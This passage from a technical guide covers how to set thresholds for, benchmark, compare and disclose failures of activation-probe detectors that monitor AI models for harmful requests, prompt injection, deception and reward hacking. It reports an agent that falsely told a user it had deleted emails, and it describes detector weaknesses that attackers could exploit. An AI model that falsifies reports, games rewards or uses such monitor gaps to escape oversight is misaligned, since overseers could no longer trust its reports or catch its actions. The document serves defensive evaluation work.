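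Weighting false alarms against misses also sets no limit on either. If only a high score raises an alarm, Detector B from the first section has an FPR of 1% and misses 80% of harmful cases. If a middle score also raises an alarm, the FPR is 11% and the detector misses none. With false alarms counting ten times as much as misses, the weighted errors are 8.2% and 10%, so minimizing weighted error gives the threshold that misses 80%. Someone has to look at that result and decide whether the detector is worth running.

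The ranking rule suits a detector that blocks users automatically, or a company that has promised a maximum rate of false alarms. The rule needs only harmless cases, which are usually plentiful. Cost weighting suits a first filter or an internal monitor, where developers have realistic examples of both harmful and harmless cases and can defend how they weigh missed detections against false alarms. It's also convenient when one threshold has to serve several types of traffic.

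Developers can choose a threshold by weighing missed detections against false alarms on validation data, then test it on fresh harmless units. If none of 59 independent units raises an alarm, the false positive rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. This holds only if they don't keep adjusting the threshold and retesting it on the same units.

### Two thresholds and a larger model

A system can send cases where the probe is uncertain to a larger model. In Kramár and colleagues' design, the system passes a request if the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold, raises an alarm if the score is at or above an upper threshold, and sends everything in between to Gemini to classify.

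The search for good pairs of thresholds starts by sending every request in the validation data to the larger model. It then hands requests back to the probe from the top or bottom of the score range, whichever adds less error per call avoided. This produces a list of policies, ordered from the most calls to the larger model to the fewest. A company could meet an exact computing budget by switching at random between two of them, but attackers could then resend a request until they got the more lenient policy. The policy with the lowest error never requires this randomness.

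The record should contain both thresholds and the share of traffic that falls between them. For the best combination of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper gives this share as 8% in a figure but about 3% in an appendix. The difference matters for budgeting because calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash make up most of the cost.

The FPR of the whole system is a + bc, where a is the share of harmless requests that reach the upper threshold, b is the share that fall between the two thresholds, and c is the share of those in-between requests that the larger model flags. If a is 0.1%, b is 8% and c is 5%, the FPR is 0.5%. The larger model's FPR on ordinary traffic is the wrong value for c, because the probe forwards the requests that look suspicious. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of short ordinary prompts in the Google tests but 14.1% of short hard negatives.

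Developers need to check for missed attacks separately. The larger model never receives an attack that scores below the lower threshold, so improving that model cannot help catch it. Developers therefore need realistic harmful examples to set the lower threshold, even if they control the final false alarms with harmless data alone.

The ranking rule can also work for a two-stage system, provided the developers fix the lower threshold first. In Anthropic's system, for example, they could give each harmless calibration unit its combined score from both classifiers if the probe escalates it, and the lowest possible score otherwise. They could then rank these scores as before, and the bound would apply to the final refusals.

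When either of two detectors can raise the alarm, their false alarms can add up. *ReAP* (2026), a study of runtime failure monitors, notes that separate guarantees for two monitors don't guarantee the same rate for the pair. Two budgets of 5% allow a combined FPR of up to 10%. To guarantee 5% overall, developers could give each detector a budget of 2.5% and a confidence level of 97.5%, which raises the minimum number of harmless units from 59 to 146. *ReAP* instead treats the separate budgets as settings and measures the combined rate on held-out runs. This is simpler but gives an estimate rather than a guarantee.

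A two-stage policy also needs a rule for requests that the larger model fails to answer. In early runs of Google's automated search for jailbreaks, the scoring counted a missing response as a successful attack, and the search began to produce extremely long prompts that crashed the servers. If a deployed system lets a request through whenever the larger model fails to respond, a real attacker could use similar prompts to get past the detector.

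## What the benchmark report must contain

After setting the threshold, developers run the complete detector on a benchmark and publish a report of the results. Users rely on this report to decide whether to install the detector, so the report must describe the released version at its released threshold, not the best probe from an experiment. The table lists what the report must contain at minimum, with the entries filled in for one of Gao's monitors, which combines activations with features of the wording to recognise high-stakes requests.

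| Field | What to report | Gao's combined monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Detector version | Version number and file hashes | Combined monitor, threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget |
| Benchmark version | Revision, split and any filtering | Test split of the high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues |
| Units | Number of harmful, harmless and undecided cases | 302 high-stakes and 302 harmless requests |
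| AUROC | The value, and the unit that it ranks | 0.957, per request |
| Realized FPR | False alarms at the released threshold | 2 of 302 (0.7%) |
| TPR | Harmful cases caught at the same threshold | 194 of 302 (64.2%) |
| Intervals | A 95% interval for each rate, and the method | 0.2–2.4% for the FPR, 58.7–69.4% for the TPR |
| Subgroups | Counts for each source, language or type of harm | Requests grouped by medical specialty |
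| Scores per example | Score, label, group and case identifier | Stored scores with case identities |

Gao publishes only rates for this test, but they fit 302 requests of each kind. Counts are more useful because they show how few errors a rate may represent. Here, an FPR of 0.7% represents two false alarms, and one more would raise it to 1%.

The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula, a standard method that treats requests as independent. But requests about the same medical specialty resemble each other, so Gao resamples whole specialties, which gives wider intervals. For example, the combined monitor caught 26.5 percentage points more of the high-stakes requests than a classifier that used only the wording. A simple calculation that treats requests as independent gives an interval of about 19 to 34 points for this gain, while Gao's interval is 15 to 43. A report that gives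 an interval without its method could therefore overstate how certain the result is.

### What AUROC leaves out

A benchmark report should give both the false positive rate (FPR) budget and the realized FPR. Gao's combined monitor for predicting refusals has a lower AUROC than the one for high-stakes requests (0.935 compared with 0.957), but at thresholds set for a 5% FPR budget, it catches more of its target cases (72% compared with 64%). The two monitors were tested on different datasets. Their realized FPRs also differ (2.4% for refusals and 0.7% for high-stakes requests), because the threshold rule used a larger safety margin for the smaller calibration set. Without both the budget and the realized rate, a reader could misquote the high-stakes result as "64% at an FPR of 5%".

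AUROC can also fall while a detector becomes more useful. Gao retrained the refusal monitor with an objective that rewards good ranking only at FPRs up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget the share of refusals caught rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Someone choosing between the two versions by AUROC would have picked the worse one for that budget. The result doesn't show that this kind of objective reliably improves detectors, because Gao had already seen the test results and a similar objective for the 5% budget cut detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

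*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between AUROC and detection. The paper tests nine models as agents on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or clearing a mailbox. Each of the 477 task variants adds pressure, for example a notice from a manager, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. An agent falsifies its report when it explicitly claims something that the record of its actions contradicts. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota, deleted nothing, and told the user that it had deleted all the eligible email threads.

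To detect such reports, Zhang and colleagues replay the finished transcript through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and apply logistic regression probes to its layer 27 activations. A trajectory's score is the highest score of any token in the agent's text. They train separate probes for falsification, concealment and evasive wording, and a combined detector flags a trajectory if any of the three does. On trajectories from Gemini models, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 and the combined detector 0.943.

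| FPR per neutral turn | Falsified reports caught | 95% interval | Deceptive reports caught by the combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 9–34% | 7 of 39 (17.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 41–71% | 14 of 39 (35.9%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 91–100% | 29 of 39 (74.4%) |

With the same AUROC, the falsification probe catches a fifth of the falsified reports or all of them, depending on the threshold.

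The table also mixes two units. The TPR is per trajectory, but the FPR is per turn, and the trajectories in the benchmark average 16 turns. If alarms on different turns were independent, an FPR of 2% per turn would stop 28% of honest 16-turn trajectories. The AUROC gives a way to check this. 1 − AUROC is the average share of harmless cases that score above a harmful one. Each harmful case that the detector misses scores no higher than the threshold, so every false alarm scores above it. This means that

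FPR ≤ (1 − AUROC) / (1 − TPR).

If the AUROC compares whole trajectories, as the counts of 37 positives and 295 negatives suggest, the FPR per trajectory at the 2% threshold is at most 0.021/0.432, or about 5%. False alarms must therefore be concentrated in a few trajectories, which is good for users. At the 5% threshold, the TPR is 100%, so the formula sets no limit on the FPR. If alarms were independent, that threshold would stop 56% of honest trajectories. The actual share is unknown, but it could be calculated from stored scores for each trajectory.

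A report needs separate counts for each type of deception that the detector is meant to catch. Falsification makes up nearly all the positives in the combined result, so that result can't show whether the detector recognises concealment or evasive wording. The combined detector also catches seven fewer positive trajectories than the falsification probe at a 2% false-alarm rate, even though its test set contains two more. Its three probes share one false-alarm budget, so each probably needs a stricter threshold.

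Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled the trajectories in AgentDecept, judging each one three times, and could leave a case undecided. Of GPT-6 Astra's 477 trajectories, 405 received a firm verdict, and 7 of those (1.7%) were judged deceptive. The rate over all 477 could be anywhere from 1.5% to 16.6%, depending on the 72 undecided cases. Dropping undecided cases from a detector's test set can also make the detector look better than it is, since cases that a judge can't decide may also be hard for a probe. Gemini 3.8 Flash also wrote the synthetic training dialogues for the concealment and evasion probes, so the probes may partly have learned to detect deception as Gemini portrays it.

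### Figures separated from their test

Press reports in October 2026 give two results for Goodfire's monitor for the open model Kimi K3: 94% of reward hacking caught with 8.7% false alarms, and 93% caught with 5.5% false alarms. The results could come from two thresholds on one benchmark, from two benchmarks, or from counting by run in one case and by step in the other.

Even "8.7% false alarms" could mean either the FPR or the share of alarms that are wrong. In a benchmark of 1,000 runs, half of them with reward hacking, a detector that catches 94% raises 470 correct alarms. It also raises about 44 false alarms under the first meaning and 45 under the second, so the ambiguity hardly matters there. But suppose a company then monitors 10,000 runs, of which only 100 involve reward hacking. Along with 94 correct alarms, the detector raises about 861 false ones under the first meaning, which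 would require a team of reviewers, or 9 under the second, which would require a few minutes of review a day.

At least half of the runs in Goodfire's own experiments contained reward hacking, so a reader of benchmark results might never notice the difference. Neither pair of figures should be compared with those of other detectors until someone has traced it to a named test in the full paper that accompanies Goodfire's post of 17 September 2026. The press figures would have been much more useful with a label such as "per run, on this benchmark, at the released threshold".

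### What the detector adds to a simpler method

The benchmark report should include at least one comparator, a simpler or existing method that receives the same information at the same time as the detector. Even a detector with a high TPR at a low FPR is unnecessary if a word-count classifier does as well. For Gao's high-stakes data, the comparator is a classifier that uses only the wording. For refusals, the classifier also uses three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is given the same prompt and predicts what will happen.

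| Test | Budget | Text comparator, TPR (FPR) | Combined monitor, TPR (FPR) | Gain in TPR, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 5% | 37.7% (0.3%) | 64.2% (0.7%) | 26.5 (15.3 to 42.7) |
| High-stakes requests | 10% | 66.6% (5.0%) | 74.2% (2.3%) | 7.6 (−1.9 to 22.1) |
| Refusals | 5% | 61.3% (4.7%) | 71.9% (2.4%) | 10.6 (7.5 to 13.9) |
| Refusals | 10% | 74.1% (11.8%) | 78.2% (9.1%) | 4.1 (1.2 to 6.9) |

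These are real gains, because the combined monitor catches more and raises fewer false alarms in three of the four rows, and in the fourth it raises two false alarms instead of one. The activation probe's 12-point lead over the text classifier when used alone on high-stakes requests is less convincing, because the interval runs from −3.9 to 36.3 and the probe trailed by 2.0 points at the 10% budget. A company that already has a good text classifier might benefit most from adding the released probe to it, and needs the combined result to judge whether it would.

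The base model computes its activations from the text it receives, so an ideal classifier given the same text could do at least as well as any probe. A probe's gain over one text classifier therefore doesn't mean that the activations contain information missing from the text. Practical classifiers are far from ideal, and a probe may find in one multiplication what a small text model would need thousands of examples to learn. But if the text classifier receives less text than the base model, for example because it isn't given the system prompt, the probe's advantage may come entirely from the missing text.

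The comparison should include running cost and delay alongside accuracy, because a probe that is only as accurate as a much more expensive comparator can still be a good first filter. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every interaction with a second model of similar ability could double the cost. In Gao's measurements on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, capturing the activations of one layer added no measurable delay for single requests and 0.067% for batches of eight. These figures exclude the probe itself, and Gao didn't match the amount of computation used by the activation monitor and the text comparator.

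### The model's own refusals as a comparator

The base model is an obvious comparator for detectors of harmful requests, because it already refuses many of them. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) made this comparison for 15 open models and 38 activation-based detectors in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. A model either refuses a prompt or doesn't, so its refusals give only one FPR and one TPR. They therefore counted how many harmless prompts each model refused, set every detector's threshold to flag exactly that number, and compared how many harmful prompts the model refused with how many the detector flagged.

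The test set has 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts. Writers of other prompts or a model reworded them to look like the opposite class. Some harmful requests use slang or misspellings, some give a respectable reason, and others are embedded in a jailbreak. Some harmless prompts contain an alarming word. For example, one asks for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. The activation detectors all had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary prompts, so easier data would have shown little difference between them.

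The researchers read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template before the reply. Latent Guard, an earlier detector, compares the activation at each layer with the average activations for harmful and harmless examples. The table gives medians over the 15 models, at a median false positive rate of 4.5%.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
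| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 22.5% |
| Linear probe, end of instruction | 31.5% |
| Small neural network, end of instruction | 36.0% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 23.9% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, just before the reply | 30.1% |

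At the end of the instruction, none of the activation detectors clearly beats the model's refusals. The neural network on activations also does about as well as the one on sentence embeddings, which a separate small model computes from the text. Just before the reply, Latent Guard does beat the refusals. Its median gain within a model is 7.4 points, while subtracting the medians in the table would overstate it as 12.

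Mishra and colleagues argue that this gain comes from detecting that the model is about to refuse rather than from recognising harm. They compared pairs of models on prompts that one refused and the other answered. A detector that judged only the prompt would produce the same ranking for both models and score 0 on their statistic. A detector that only estimates how likely the model is to begin with a refusal scores 0.49. Latent Guard scored 0.05 at the end of the instruction and 0.42 just before the reply. Of the 38 detectors, all that scored above 0.25 beat the refusals, by 4 to 10 points, and none that scored below 0.18 had a median gain of more than 3 points.

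A detector like Latent Guard catches cases where the model nearly refused, but it will probably miss a harmful request that the model readily answers. For example, Gemma 3 12B told a user who mentioned fraud prevention about common techniques for fabricating invoices, and Latent Guard missed the request at both positions. A company that wants an independent check on its model would do better with a separately trained classifier.

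The refusal labels weaken the comparison somewhat, because the study counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In a check of 135 replies to harmful prompts that were counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in other words. The models' refusals therefore catch more than 32%, and part of Latent Guard's gain may reflect refusals that the list missed. Each model's threshold also depends on only about 24 flagged harmless prompts.

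The study tests fairly simple detectors that read one position, on models of up to 32 billion parameters. It doesn't test attention probes or detectors that pool scores over a whole conversation, such as those for Gemini, so its experiments can't support its title as a claim about probes in general. The method is still worth copying. Any team with a detector for harmful requests can count its model's refusals on the same test set, which would show readers how many harmful requests the detector catches beyond those the model refuses. Deceptive agents don't usually refuse, so a detector for them can be compared with a prompted model that reads the same transcript. Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison for their probes, although their labels come from a model that read the transcripts.

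### Results that depend on the mix of cases

The pooled results of Mishra and colleagues hide large differences between types of harmful request. The models refused 64.8% of requests with altered wording but only 4.7% of those with a persuasive justification. Most activation detectors caught fewer requests than the models refused in the first group and more in the second, so the detectors would have looked better on a benchmark of mainly persuasive prompts.

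The harmless cases matter as much as the harmful ones. When the researchers set the threshold using only harmless prompts with alarming words, the linear probe at the end of the instruction caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the refusals did. But at that threshold it also flagged 59% of the harmless prompts inside jailbreak wrappers, compared with 4% for the refusals. A developer who left those wrapped prompts out of the test could publish the 47-point gain with an accurate false positive rate and still mislead readers.

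A high detection rate on disguised attacks can come with a high false positive rate. With a threshold set on ordinary harmless prompts, the same type of probe flagged 72% of the persuasive harmful requests that the models had answered, but also 35% of the reworded harmless prompts. Developers have to measure the actual false positive rate on harmless cases that are as difficult as the harmful ones.

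Comparators need the same care with thresholds. No type of rewording lowered Llama Guard 3's AUROC by more than 0.03, but its standard verdict caught only 11% of the persuasive requests whose plain versions it had flagged. A report that used only this verdict would make the guard model look very weak, although at a matched FPR it caught more than any of the text classifiers. Publishing both results shows how well the guard model works as supplied and how well it could work if users reset its threshold.

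### Three levels of claim

The eight fields of Gao's Operational Validity Contract, such as the alarm unit and the comparator, determine which claim a benchmark result can support. Zhang and colleagues' FPR per turn, for example, can't support a promise about whole trajectories, because the unit differs. Gao distinguishes three levels, each of which requires the evidence for the level before it:

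1. **The information is accessible.** A probe fixed during development ranks new cases well.
2. **The probe adds predictive value.** It beats a capable comparator with the same information, and the interval for the gain, calculated over independent units, lies above zero.
3. **The alarm policy is valid.** At a threshold set on separate data, the detector stays within its false-alarm budget and catches enough cases in a test whose minimum size the developers set beforehand. They also have to check whether the population has changed and state what alarms cost.

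None of Gao's four cases reached the third level.

| Case | What the monitor predicts | Highest level | What blocked the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Whether a request is high-stakes | Adds predictive value | No minimum test size set beforehand; caught less than 80% at both budgets |
| Refusals | Whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse | Adds predictive value | The same |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | Information accessible | No gain over the text comparator |
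| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail | Information accessible | No clear gain over the text comparator |

AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench would also have failed the third level for other reasons. On AgentDojo, the test had 38 cases with an unsafe attempt instead of the required 40, and false alarms exceeded the 10% budget. On ST-WebAgentBench, adding activations to the text comparator raised AUROC by 0.02 (interval −0.01 to 0.06), and there were too few calibration cases to set any threshold.

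The 80% minimum is Gao's choice, and Gao doesn't present it as right for every use. A company might be glad to catch 64% of high-stakes requests with two false alarms in 302. The rule about setting the test size beforehand is harder to dismiss, since developers who can stop collecting cases whenever the result looks good will sometimes stop on a lucky result. But the rule means that no reanalysis can raise an old benchmark to the third level, however good its results. All four cases fell short, so it's clear that the scheme can reject claims, but nobody knows yet how hard it would be for a good detector to pass.

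The levels are useful even without these particular limits, because developers can use them to see which comparison is missing. The AgentDecept probes have evidence for the first level but no text comparator for the second. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, the simple probes at the end of the instruction also reach the first level, but most don't reach the second because they nearly tie with sentence embeddings. Neither result supports a claim that a company can switch on the alarm and expect a known number of interruptions. Even a valid alarm policy isn't quite enough evidence that the detector prevents harm, because a correct alarm can come too late, such as after an email has been sent. Gao treats the benefit of acting on an alarm as a separate question.

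## Known failure modes and how to record them

A detector with low average error rates on its benchmarks can still fail on almost every input of one kind. Papers usually cover this risk with a limitations sentence such as "performance may degrade on out-of-distribution inputs". Users can't test that claim or tell whether it applies to their own inputs.

Developers can replace the paragraph with a list of entries, each describing one failure precisely enough for someone else to reproduce it. The table shows a complete entry for a failure from *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, the March 2026 study of probes meant to distinguish test prompts from real use. The study's code and data are public.

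| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A real user's prompt, rewritten as a multiple-choice question or a structured word problem |
| Affected outcome | False alarm: the probe classifies the prompt as a test |
| Measured size | 94.5% of rewritten prompts at layer 24, compared with 0.0% of free-form user prompts |
| Test set | "Bench-Deploy": opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats, rewritten by the language model DeepSeek-V3, with leaked answers removed |
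| Versions affected | Logistic regression on the last token of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on benchmark questions and free-form user prompts; 94.3 to 94.6% at all five layers reported |
| Workaround | Retrain with both formats under both labels, which lowers the rate to 7.2% at layer 24 |
| Status | Open in the original probe; reduced in the retrained one |

The probe's measured error rate depends on the version of the test set. DeepSeek had filled in answers for some of the rewritten questions. The probe misclassified 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites with those answers included, and 94 to 95% without them. The paper doesn't say how many rewritten prompts there were, so a developer who adopted this entry would have to count them in the public dataset before adding a confidence interval.

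The same probe detected none of the test prompts written as ordinary conversation. This failure needs its own entry because it produces missed cases rather than false alarms.

Both failures come from the training data. The original probe learned from benchmark questions labelled as tests and free-form prompts labelled as real use, so the format alone predicted the label. The paired training data add conversational test prompts and benchmark-style user prompts, so each format occurs with both labels. After this change, the probe misclassified 4.8 to 7.2% of the rewritten user prompts, depending on the layer, and recognised at least 98.6% of the conversational test prompts.

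"Reduced" is a more accurate status than "fixed", because the retrained probe's test data came from the same four datasets as its training data. All the conversational test prompts came from one dialogue dataset, MuTual, so the probe may have learned to recognise MuTual's style. A test on conversational prompts from another source could show whether it did.

### Alarms triggered by wording

Detectors of harmful requests can depend on surface patterns too. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the last token of several open models and tested them on unfamiliar and reworded prompts. The researchers made "cleaned" versions of harmful prompts by asking GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words with harmless ones and keep the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

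| Test prompts | Type of error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training datasets | Both | 0–1.2% |
| Harmful prompts from two unseen datasets | Missed cases | 56.6–100% |
| Harmless prompts from an unseen dataset | False alarms | 4.8–20.8% |
| Cleaned prompts | False alarms | 63–92% |
| Cleaned prompts, then paraphrased | False alarms | 0–17.3% |
| Harmless prompts with alarming words | False alarms | 40–80% |

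The paper reports that accuracy fell to between 8 and 37% on the cleaned prompts. These prompts are harmless, so low accuracy means false alarms, but the paper's table caption describes the result as high accuracy on cleaned malicious content. Stating the affected outcome in every entry prevents this kind of confusion.

Paraphrasing the cleaned prompts removed most of the false alarms, which is good evidence that the probes reacted to the phrasing of the request. Word counts also did almost as well as the probes on familiar data. But the instructions to GPT-4o give "lauder clothes" as an example replacement for "launder money", so some of the cleaned prompts may be odd English. The false-alarm rate could be lower on natural harmless questions with the same structure.

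Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, which may partly explain the missed cases on unseen datasets. Their probe caught 7.5% or 29% of HarmBench, one of the two harmful datasets, depending on its training data. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), a probe on the same Llama 3.1 8B model had an AUROC of about 0.81 on HarmBench without training on it. David and Fomin trained on a wider mix of datasets, so the comparison is only suggestive.

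Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was harmful. The models were right on 96.5 to 100% of prompts in two harmful and two harmless datasets. The team concludes that the models understand harmfulness but the probes don't use this knowledge. That is plausible, but the published results cover only the original prompts, not the cleaned ones. The models might also raise false alarms on harmless requests phrased like dangerous ones.

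The workaround field should include failed attempts so that users don't repeat them. Here, probes that read the first or middle layer instead of the last still caught only 23 to 46% of harmful prompts in an unseen dataset. On cleaned prompts, logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the original type of classifier.

David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, tested a different workaround. They added an instruction to classify the input after the user's message and read the probe at the end of that instruction. On datasets not used in training, this raised the average AUROC by 0.038 on Llama, 0.032 on Gemma and 0.006 on Qwen, where it was already near the maximum. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so they don't claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness itself.

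A workaround can also cause a new failure. When David and Fomin asked Llama only to read the message carefully, AUROC improved on two datasets but fell from 0.83 to 0.63 on a third. After applying a workaround, developers should rerun every test on their list, including those the detector had passed.

### A fix that works only in some places

Probes that look for prompt injections, such as the instructions planted in the AgentDojo benchmark, have a similar problem. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) built three kinds of harmless test case from AgentDojo. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the planted text. A "look-alike" has a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. The third kind contains an ordinary instruction to a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

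They then added clean runs and look-alikes to the training data as harmless examples, along with some plain-text attacks. The table gives the share of harmless cases flagged at a threshold of 0.5, as a median across six open models. Every column uses the same classifier, and "new applications" are those absent from the probe's training data.

| Harmless case | Familiar applications, before | After | New applications, before | After |
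|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alike, format used in training | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Look-alike, two other formats | 92% | 49% | 69% | 21% |
| Instruction to a person | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |

An entry that marked the look-alike problem as fixed would be wrong for a company whose documents use one of the other two formats. The extra training data also reduced the share of plain-text attacks caught at the same threshold from 89% to 58% in new applications, but barely changed it in familiar ones (97% to 96%).

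An entry should also state the threshold. With the standard training method from earlier work, the probe flagged 98% of look-alikes in familiar applications at a threshold of 0.5, but 22% at a threshold set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs. The second figure is more relevant to a company that sets its threshold using ordinary traffic.

### Long prompts

The Gemini probes had to find harmful requests hidden in prompts of up to about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues found that some designs missed nearly all of these requests, while others flagged most long harmless prompts.

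| Probe | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts | False alarms, short ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 0.6% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 value vectors | 0.0% | 82.14% | 1.12% |
| Selected probe (rolling windows) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 0.7% |

The long harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. For 50 harmful tokens to receive half of an attention probe's total weight in a prompt of that length, each needs about 18,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. This requires a q-score about 9.8 higher in the attention probe formula. Training only on short prompts does little to teach a probe so large a difference.

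Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but the chance of a false alarm then grows with the number of tokens in a prompt, as it does with the number of actions an agent takes. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would have a 1% chance of a false alarm, and a prompt of 900,000 would almost certainly raise one. This explains how a probe could flag about 1% of short ordinary prompts and 82% of long ones, which a user who tested it only on short prompts would not have noticed.

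The selected probe uses rolling windows, which make a single high-scoring token less likely to raise an alarm, and it didn't need long prompts in training. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources. Developers should record both workarounds, because the second might be practical for a team with shorter prompts.

The paper doesn't make clear how many attacks were used to measure miss rates. One table lists 1,718 long attacks in the test data, but another passage reports that 436 remained after overlaps with the training data were removed. Most of the published rates fit neither number but match 231 attacks exactly. If the test set had 231 attacks, the selected probe missed 7, and the 95% interval for its miss rate is 1.5 to 6.1%, compared with 2.3 to 4.0% for 1,718 attacks.

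People can also deliberately adapt their inputs to evade a detector, and the improvements to the Gemini probes did little to prevent this.

### Tests that found nothing and tests nobody ran

Users need to know whether a failure is missing from the list because the developers tested for it and didn't find it, or because they never tested for it. The table shows how Kale and Vishwanath could record this for their retrained probe in familiar applications.

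| Condition | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes in the format used in training | Found, reduced | 11% flagged, down from 95% |
| Look-alikes in two other formats | Found, partly reduced | 49% flagged, down from 92% |
| Attacks with a goal absent from training | Tested, not found | Results similar to those for familiar goals |
| Look-alikes in the three remaining attack formats | Never tested | None |
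| Attacks that use a new bank account or email address | Never tested | AgentDojo reuses one attacker account in each application |
| A different system prompt | Never tested | All runs used the same one |

The untested account details could matter a lot. If the probe has partly learned to recognise the attacker's account number, it will do worse on real attacks, which use other accounts. The probe still ranked attacks well in new applications with different accounts, so recognising the account number probably doesn't fully explain its success.

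Software security has a similar format, VEX, for stating whether a known vulnerability affects a product. *VEX Use Cases* (2022), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation. A product marked "affected" also needs a statement of what users should do. Detector entries could use these statuses, but they need a fifth, "never tested", because "under investigation" implies that an update is coming when nobody may be working on one. They also need a failure rate, because a detector usually fails on some cases but not all.

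When a test finds no failures, the entry should give the number of cases tested, because a small test can find no failures, or no false alarms, even when the true rate is substantial.

The record of a passed test also needs to include the expected verdict. In the prompt-format study, neither the original nor the retrained probe classified any of 920 prompts from safety benchmarks as tests. Each probe made no errors if the prompts count as "real use" because they read like users' requests, but 920 errors if they count as "test" because they come from benchmarks.

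An empty failure list is uninformative without a list of the tests that were run. A team that passed 20 tests and a team that ran none would publish the same empty list. Users who compare only the number of failures would also penalise developers who test more thoroughly. Even a long list of passed tests can't cover failures that nobody has thought of. CISA's *VEX Status Justification* (2022) similarly warns that a statement about software covers only specific known vulnerabilities.

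Developers can't test every condition, but they can publish a list of those they considered and mark the ones they didn't test. Long prompts, other languages, unfamiliar formats and harmless text that resembles an attack are reasonable starting points for most text detectors. The list should also include installation faults, such as the invalid activations from Gemma-3-4B in float16. It has to name the base model's version, because a model update can make an unchanged probe less accurate and bring back a failure marked as resolved.

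### Publish, delay or restrict?

A public failure list lets users choose workarounds and auditors repeat the tests, but it can also show attackers which inputs a detector misses. Kale and Vishwanath acknowledge this risk. They published their analysis without releasing new attacks, since all their attack formats were already public.

| | Full publication | Delayed publication | Auditor-only access |
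|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act on the entry | Everyone at once, including attackers | Developers first, then everyone | Developers and auditors |
| Main risk | Attackers use the failure before users can protect themselves | Attackers find the failure during the delay, while users don't know about it | Users keep relying on the detector for inputs that it misses |
| Most suitable for | False alarms and failures that are already public | Missed cases that developers can fix soon | Dangerous missed cases without a fix |

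The argument for publishing all known failures is strongest when the detector and its base model are public. An attacker can then run both privately and look for failures, so withholding the list mainly keeps honest users uninformed. When the detector is inside a closed service, each attempt to find a failure may leave a trace or get an account blocked, so a published list would save an attacker more effort and risk.

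Delayed publication is common in software security, where the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. This only works if outside finders have a way to reach the vendor. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks, although companies can usually implement a fix once they know about one. Professional Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have suggested principles for programmes that receive such reports.

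A delay also helps only if a fix can reach users. A company can replace a detector on its own servers for everyone at once, but copies of published weights stay in use until each user updates them. The detector may also be difficult to fix. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that flaws in machine-learning models are often harder to identify precisely than ordinary software flaws, yet can be easy to exploit. As the injection probes show, retraining can remove a failure in one setting but leave much of it in another.

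Auditor-only access keeps dangerous details private for longer, but users then have to trust the auditor and can't check whether the failure affects them. It also makes it easy for developers to hide embarrassing results. Requiring a public notice for every restricted entry would limit this. The notice could give the type of outcome, the general severity, the versions affected, any safe workaround, the auditor's name and a date for reviewing the restriction, while the triggering condition and test inputs stay private.

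By default, developers should publish a false-alarm entry as soon as they have checked that it doesn't also reveal a serious missed case, since users whose legitimate requests trigger alarms benefit most from these entries. The check is needed because one shortcut can cause both errors, as it did in the prompt-format study. For serious missed cases, developers should publish the notice at once, give an auditor the test inputs, and release the remaining details after a fix or on a fixed date. If the details would still enable serious harm on that date, the auditor, not the developers alone, should decide whether to extend the restriction.

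## Version numbers, revalidation and a complete release record

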